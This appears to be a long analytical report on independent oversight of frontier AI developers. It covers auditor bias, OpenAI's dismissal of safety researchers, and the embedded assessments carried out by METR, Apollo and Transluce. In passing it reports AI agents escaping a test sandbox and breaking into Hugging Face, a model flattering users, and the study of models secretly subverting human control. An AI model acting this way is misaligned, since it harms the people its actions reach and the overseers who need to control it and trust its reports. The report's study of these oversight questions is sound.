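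The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports in 1976. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot sends NASA an account of what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

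The system has limits that would matter for AI. Because reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common a mistake is. There are far fewer frontier developers than pilots, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide who sent it. And people can report only mistakes they have noticed. The United crew knew they'd had a narrow escape, but the TWA crew thought they were following their clearance and had nothing to report. Confidential reporting would help AI developers mainly by letting other companies learn from one company's narrow escape that a belief they still hold is wrong.

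SB 53 does less to collect reports of near misses. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law keeps the reports out of public records. But legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so developers would often not have to report a model that briefly escaped control and hurt nobody.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

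The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model.

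OpenAI did not give all three the same explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. The letter adds that she once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

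OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details, and in its comments to Fortune it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The claim that OpenAI dismissed someone for talking to METR therefore rests on Korbak's account, and the claim concerns only his dismissal.

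The main factual dispute is whether OpenAI's rules were clear when the researchers acted. Dated copies of the policies and Korbak's messages to METR could probably settle it in his case. Each side has reasons to present itself well. OpenAI may also be withholding details to protect its former employees' privacy or its own legal position, so its silence is weak evidence that it had no good reason.

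The effect on other staff could be serious even if OpenAI was right. The researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers are not neutral, but employees who can't tell what could get them dismissed have an obvious reason to tell an assessor as little as possible. An assessor looking for faked results could still work from logs, but one trying to understand why staff sincerely thought a test was contained would lose some of the best evidence.

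OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in confidentiality. Assessors see trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, and a company would probably show them less if it could not discipline employees for careless disclosures. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help both sides. SB 53 would not make such rules unnecessary, because private assessors such as METR are not on its list of people to whom employees may safely report a danger.

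The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme that places METR and three other organisations inside the company. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

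## Can an honest outside auditor be relied on to disagree?

Adding one outsider to a group of like-minded reviewers helps because the outsider makes different mistakes. The benefit shrinks if the outsider starts to interpret evidence the way the company does, which can happen without bribes or threats. Much of the research on this comes from accounting, where companies have long hired and paid the firms that check their books.

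### Why good accountants do bad audits

In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. That year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which increased the penalties for accounting fraud. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, published that November, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that the Act would not solve the problem. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, they thought unconscious bias in honest auditors did more harm than corruption.

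Accounting rules are often ambiguous, so an auditor can usually find a defensible reason to accept a client's figures. In one survey, 67 percent of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half of their clients over how to account for various items. Companies also hire, pay and sometimes fire their auditors, a problem described in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review). The auditor knows the client's staff but not the investors who might lose money. A critical report causes trouble immediately, while any harm from a lenient one is distant and may never come. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call their account of this "moral seduction" theory, because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

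An AI evaluator is in much the same position but has fewer rules to rely on. Sincere staff may even be harder to disagree with than dishonest ones. Research from 2013, cited in the Journal of Accountancy, found that even experienced auditors fail to seek further evidence when a client's explanation seems plausible. People who believe their own explanation probably make it sound more plausible.

### Testing auditors for bias

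Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which the accounting rules supplied no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and the investor's auditors approved them 21 percent of the time.

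That is a modest difference, equal to two extra approvals in every 25 cases, but a few words in a questionnaire produced it, with no real client or contract at stake. The participants also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". More experienced auditors did no better than junior ones. But the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the cases had no agreed answer and every participant had a client.

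Half of the auditors in each group worked out their own figures before they saw the company's. The order made no detectable difference, although Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had argued that approving someone else's biased figures leads to more bias. Asking AI evaluators for their own estimate first may still stop them from sticking too closely to the company's number, but it probably won't remove any loyalty to the company.

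Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments to see whether people could drop a bias when they were paid to. Each involved 112 volunteers in groups of four, made up of the buyer and the seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each of them. The agents first gave their side a valuation of the company, then gave the experimenters a private one that was supposed to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure.

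| | Buyers' agents, private valuation | Sellers' agents, private valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varied how agents were paid | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Experiment that varied how well agents knew their clients | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

Agents who were knowingly exaggerating could have dropped the exaggeration in private and collected the money, but most seem to have believed what they told their clients. They knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by $0.13 million on average, but it was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

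They also overestimated their own accuracy. In the experiment on relationships, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were. An overseer therefore learns little from an evaluator's sincere assurance that the client had no influence.

The way clients paid their agents had no significant effect on the private valuations. Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped for a further payment at the client's discretion. Agents on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their client but did so anyway, so working for one side was apparently enough to bias their valuations.

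### Do disclosure and pay for accuracy help?

The $3 bonus did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but nobody gave a private valuation without the bonus, so we can't tell. The bonus was also small, and no participant risked a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said in public, but argue that professionals probably feel this pressure more strongly. If so, an evaluator who has publicly praised a developer's safety work may find it harder to see a problem later.

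These experiments did not test disclosure. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore doubted that it would help, because investors who learn of a conflict of interest can't tell how much to discount the auditor's opinion. They also warned that disclosure could make auditors more biased, perhaps because people who have given a warning feel less obliged to hold back. Daylian Cain's dissertation, supervised by Moore and Loewenstein, examines disclosure's "many shortcomings" in more detail. Disclosure helps outsiders decide which reports to check most carefully, but it does not replace those checks.

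The 2002 article proposes changing the relationship between auditor and client. Auditors would serve fixed terms for a fee agreed at the start, and the client could not dismiss them early or rehire them afterwards. They would not sell consulting or tax services, and would wait at least five years before taking a job with a client.

### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested some of these ideas in a real market. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change the system for them.

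The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, which covered the cost of doing the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

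Under the old system, auditors often reported that factories were within the legal limit when they were not. Factories paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees, too little to cover the required sampling at most factories. At these factories, 7 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, compared with 59 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform reduced such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

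The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. That estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap a few extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so factories slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report. More accurate audits of AI companies would likewise change little if nobody acted on the results.

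Gujarat already had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. That limit resembles the rotation that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore recommended, but it did not stop false reporting, because an auditor who had to leave one factory still needed a reputation for leniency to win work at the next.

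### Which parts would help with honest bias?

The Gujarat auditors were mostly inventing numbers, so the experiment is strong evidence about dishonesty but only indirect evidence about sincere error. The researchers also tested the reforms together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the other reforms. Estimating how each reform would affect an honest but biased auditor requires judgement.

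| Reform | Effect on a dishonest auditor | Likely effect on an honest, biased auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins work | Companies can't choose auditors who already share their views |
| Central payment | The company can't buy a result | Helps if the auditor feels answerable to someone other than the company |
| Repeat measurements | Inventing results becomes risky | Honest mistakes come to light if the second measurement uses a different method |
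| Bonuses for accuracy | Honesty pays better | More careful work, but little help with a bias the auditor doesn't notice |

Assigning auditors at random is probably the best protection against honest bias, because it would help even if clients couldn't influence the auditors they hired. Suppose five evaluators would each give an honest estimate of a risk, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. An evaluator picked at random has an expected error of zero. If the company picks the one whose estimate will be most reassuring, the expected error is 1.16σ on the reassuring side. If the company has to guess the estimates beforehand, and its guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, the expected error is still 0.58σ. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to get a lenient evaluator, because an overconfident developer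 might sincerely think that the most optimistic evaluator is the most competent.

Repeat measurements would need the most adaptation for AI. Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' measurements using the same techniques, which is a good way to catch invented readings. But if a developer and its evaluator both use a test that measures the wrong ability, a third team that repeats it will get the same reassuring result, so the third team would have to design its own test. Bonuses for accuracy would also be hard to adapt, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe as directly as the smoke from a boiler.

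### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside Anthropic. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier report that Anthropic is paying Faculty and has conceded that evaluation should not work this way. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Faculty still has a conflict of interest.

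Developers can also refuse an evaluator. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. A company might have good reasons to decline, but if developers tend to avoid the evaluators most likely to disagree with them, the published reviews will look more reassuring than a fair sample would.

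A central body could assign and pay evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could stop each company from choosing its own evaluator. But if the companies controlled its budget, its evaluators might come to share the assumptions of the whole industry.

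A government body would answer to different people, but they might not be neutral either, as the doubts about CAISSI's independence show. Semafor also reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its framework for AI security, so outsiders can't see the standard it applies.

### Friends and former colleagues

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators who don't all think alike, and the pool for frontier AI is small. Many of its members have worked for the companies they would assess. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A five-year ban on moving from an evaluator to a developer would weaken the temptation to impress a future employer. It would also deter some of the best candidates, because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

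Evaluators who work on a developer's premises may also make friends there. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors going to staff drinks on Fridays until the staff "become almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

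The experiments give this worry only weak support. Moore and colleagues had some agents chat with their clients for a few minutes, while others sat beside their clients without talking or never met them. The researchers expected friendlier agents to be more biased, but found no significant difference. Agents who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million on average and the rest by $3.5 million, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. A few minutes of small talk is also a weak test of how months in the same office would affect an agent's judgment.

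Evaluators kept away from staff would miss the doubts that nobody writes down, and Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all. As a compromise, one team could collect evidence inside the company and another, which has never met the staff, could judge it.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared evaluators could leak trade secrets to rivals.

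According to Stan's account of the Reuters report, both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it does not seek to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say publicly when it has made large cuts. OpenAI has since set publication terms for the pilot it announced in November.

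Some confidentiality is legitimate, but another of Reuters' sources said that information companies regard as valuable property can include what readers need to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's right of approval also applies to the evaluators with the least experience of the company, who are the least likely to have absorbed its assumptions. Even if Anthropic never used this right to block a report, a new evaluator who hoped for more work might soften a criticism in advance.

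One proposal in the talks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from also working at another. That would make leaks less likely, but an evaluator with a single client has more to lose by offending it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood Research report on the Hugging Face break-in. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* notes that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing. Comments from a company often correct real mistakes, but if only the company comments, it will point out the sentences that are too harsh and may not notice those that are too kind. Evaluators could balance this by asking a critic of the company to comment on the same draft, or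 by publishing a list of their changes.

### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on that report at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should not have to rely on an evaluator's judgement at all. She considers the science weak, with developers' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can.

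Cotra expects publication to have several benefits. Developers would learn in useful detail how their rivals handle the same problems, which they rarely tell one another in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do, could join the debate. Publication would also allow "evaluation of the evaluators", because nobody can judge an investigation from the bare conclusion that a company's risk is acceptable. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, a company will find it harder to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator.

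Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, though they would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication is therefore mainly a check against honest error. It is a promising one because an honest but biased evaluator has no reason to hide the evidence that would reveal the bias. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, people could not have corrected a valuation by a seller's agent from the valuation alone, but they could have made their own if they had the same information about the company.

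Publication can't correct everything, because bias also affects which evidence an evaluator looks for. An investigator who thinks a sandbox is secure may never run the test that would break it, so readers will have no result to examine. Evaluators could help a little by listing the tests they considered but did not run. Publication is also never complete. METR described its methods for the Hugging Face report but did not share its prompts or code, and companies will insist on some cuts. When a missing passage is marked, readers know to be careful, but they can't know what they would have concluded from it.

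Readers have biases too, as the death-penalty experiment showed, so published evidence is most useful if it reaches people who disagree with each other and can reanalyse it.

### Do critics have motives too?

People who warn about AI also have something to gain from being right. An organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour attracts more attention and funding when it finds some, and a researcher who has predicted disaster for years would find it awkward to report that a model is safe. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a grave threat. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observes that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates from within it.

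The experiments support this objection. The buyers' agents wanted a low price, and their private valuations were too low by at least as much as those of the sellers' agents were too high. The same could happen to an evaluator whose funders and friends all expect catastrophe. It might, in good faith, search every reassuring result for flaws and accept the alarming ones too easily.

But opposing biases can partly cancel out. The two sides' private valuations averaged $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. This was partly luck, because opposing biases won't always be the same size. The results still suggest that an overseer who can't find a neutral evaluator may do better with two partisans from opposite sides than with several from the same side.

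A critic's exaggeration is also easier to correct than a developer's. A developer has the staff, the data and a strong reason to refute a false alarm about its model, but critics often lack the access they would need to show that a developer has wrongly judged its model safe. False alarms can still delay useful products, and repeated ones make people less likely to listen to a true warning. Critics should therefore publish their evidence too, along with dated predictions that others can check for one-sided errors.

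Reassurances from critics deserve extra weight, as do warnings from a company's own staff, because both go against what the speaker would be expected to say. People who doubt the critics should take particular notice when a critic with full access examines a model and finds little wrong with it.

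## What can assessors working inside a company see?

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested AI models remotely. The developer gave them a nearly finished model, they sent it questions and tasks over the internet, and they reported what it could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported such work since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined, among other things, whether the model would deceive its overseers and whether it could help plan laboratory work.

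Remote tests can correct an honest mistake about what a model can do, but they reveal very little about the people who decide what to do with it. Suppose two companies train identical models. When an agent escapes from its sandbox during a test, one company stops the test and the other lets it run. An evaluator who receives only the finished models will get the same results from both.

An outsider testing the GPT-4o update could have discovered that it flattered people, but only someone inside OpenAI could have learned that testers felt uneasy about it and that the company went ahead anyway. Testing a finished model also couldn't have shown why staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June.

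Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on its model. Apollo would benefit from this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, since the agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

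### How an embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) describes how to set one up. It proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors.

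The company and the evaluators first decide what to examine. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the company's own use of its models, especially how it monitors its agents, what limits it puts on them, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. They include whether an alarm reaches the right person and whether that person acts in time. Of the topics they list, this is the closest to the problem with OpenAI's alert in June.

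The evaluators then run their own tests on the company's live systems. They interview staff, watch demonstrations and attend meetings. They also read internal messages and documents such as incident reports, safety cases, board minutes and records of past release decisions.

Comparing the sources is especially useful for catching honest mistakes. An interview might reveal that a team assumes its sandbox is secure, an incident report might show when the team last had reason to doubt that, and a live test could show whether the assumption is true. Assessors who attend meetings can see whether staff make decisions the way the written procedure describes. The paper warns, though, that staff may censor themselves in front of assessors or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

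| Choice | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, if not continuous | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | A regular schedule, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement in advance, with access to whatever evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse |
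| Public disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure, or referral to a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body |

Continuous assessment costs the most, but a fixed end date can discourage evaluators from following up on anything unexpected. If the developer chooses the timing, it may invite evaluators when it expects good news. An overconfident developer might do this without meaning to manipulate the assessment, because it sees no need to review something it considers safe.

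The paper proposes letting developers redact sensitive information while evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. It also mentions a more troubling possibility, that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company that sincerely thought a critical report was wrong would feel justified in using it, and the public would then see mostly the reassuring reports.

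Evaluators need to be able to escalate concerns directly to the board as well as to the senior employee responsible for safety, because that employee may be the person whose belief they are questioning. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt. The list would be more useful if it also explained why the developer rejected the others, because outsiders could then examine its reasoning.

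### METR's two visits

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, testing part of the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed some of them.

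This is good evidence that an embedded assessment can correct honest error, at least about a technical system, because Anthropic could not have been hiding vulnerabilities it didn't know about. But one person examined part of one system, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up. In its account of the exercise, METR also doesn't mention any assessment of how staff responded to alarms.

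METR used the results in a wider study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models and how they used them internally. Each company also gave METR access to its most capable internal model and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A questionnaire lets an evaluator compare several companies with little effort, but a company that is sincerely mistaken will repeat its mistake in its answers.

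METR made its second visit to OpenAI, with Redwood Research, after the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there in July and August but stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries, using AI agents that were often unreliable. That analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

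The evaluators got the extra days because early drafts of the report had exposed gaps in the evidence. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of records, and OpenAI agreed to more visits. Under a fixed two-day limit, they would have had to publish the report with those gaps or not publish it.

But the investigation covered the agents' behaviour, not what staff had believed when they let the tests continue. Assessors working inside a company may not learn what staff believed unless someone includes that question in the assessment's scope.

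### Two pledges and a pilot

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei promised the evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising "employee-like access".

Anthropic then chose Faculty, an Accenture business, for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It describes evaluators who can speak directly to employees and follow decisions about how the company builds and releases its models. This access would cover how staff interpret warnings, which METR's visits mostly left out. But Anthropic acknowledged that many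 details were undecided and that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce are the assessors in OpenAI's November pilot. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the pilot's terms, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

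| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
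| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still help correct mistakes, because its findings go to people who can act on them, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

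The pilot gives less access than Altman promised. Transluce has negotiated access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw written reasoning, but it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. That description is strong evidence, because Transluce agreed to take part and has little reason to play down its own assessment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so the limits may be temporary.

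### Who chooses the questions?

OpenAI and the assessors agreed the subjects between them, and some of these suit honest error well. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests measure the right things, which is the question that would have mattered most before the GPT-4o update. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo has four claims to assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
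2. Rigorous tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

OpenAI would like all four beliefs to be true, so they are good ones for an outsider to test. But they are about models, so an assessor could confirm or refute each of them without learning how OpenAI's staff react when a test goes wrong.

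Assessors will also come across questions nobody planned for. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues would instead require the company to justify a refusal. This matters most when the company thinks a question is settled, because its engineers may see the request as a waste of their time and turn it down in good faith. Having already looked into the question should therefore not be a sufficient reason for the company to refuse.

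Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions on them, and explain how any refusals affected its conclusions. This is probably the most useful of its terms for guarding against honest mistakes. Outsiders can see from the refused requests what OpenAI thought was not worth examining, which is where its blind spots are likely to be. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but a public count of rejected candidates would help show that it was not turning away awkward ones.

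Under the pilot's publication rules, Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so it matters a great deal which reasons for removal are allowed. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

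Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal testing, so this restriction could hide the kind of finding that the public most needs. But Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take unresolved concerns to it directly. The committee could then act on an unpublished finding, but outside scientists couldn't check whether Transluce had interpreted the evidence correctly.

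### What employees can tell an assessor

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

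When a company approves a list of people assessors may interview, who is on the list can matter more than how long it is. Suppose 200 people work on a training run and 5 of them privately doubt that it is safe. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has a 41 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 5, and interviewing 60 raises the chance to 84 percent. A company that draws up the list will probably choose the people who know the work best, who are often the people who designed it. The list may therefore include none of the 5, even if nobody meant to leave them out.

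If any employee could approach an assessor in confidence, those with doubts could come forward themselves and the assessor would not have to find them. Apollo's terms make this harder. Employees may also hesitate after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, whatever its reasons. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for.

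Internal messages would also be valuable because they show what staff thought at the time, without the hindsight that affects interviews after an accident. Companies have some grounds for refusing general access because the same channels contain personal information and business plans. A narrower rule could let assessors read the messages a particular team exchanged in the days around a particular alert.

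Even when an employee does speak, Apollo can publish what they said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule most restricts the evidence that best explains an honest mistake. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team saw an odd result, assumed the test was faulty and moved on. Apollo could probably confirm the odd result from the company's records. But the assumption may exist only in the engineer's memory, in which case Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation to publish it.

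The attestation rule sensibly gives OpenAI a chance to correct employees, who can misremember or talk about work they know little about. But managers who sincerely disagree with an engineer may decline to attest to the engineer's view. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer thought. A better rule would ask OpenAI to confirm only that an employee held the view, without naming the person, and let OpenAI publish its disagreement alongside.

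### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about how much Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

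Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the four claims. Nightingale's founder had already criticised the pilot to NPR, so the memo did not come from a new, neutral observer. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

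The two accounts are partly compatible. Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may have intended to start with part of one model's training and add more later. But in November OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage alone. If Meinke described the offer correctly, it was narrower than the announcement, and Apollo could have said almost nothing about its third claim, because records of one part of training can't show what models did during internal use. The written offer and its dates would settle most of the disagreement.

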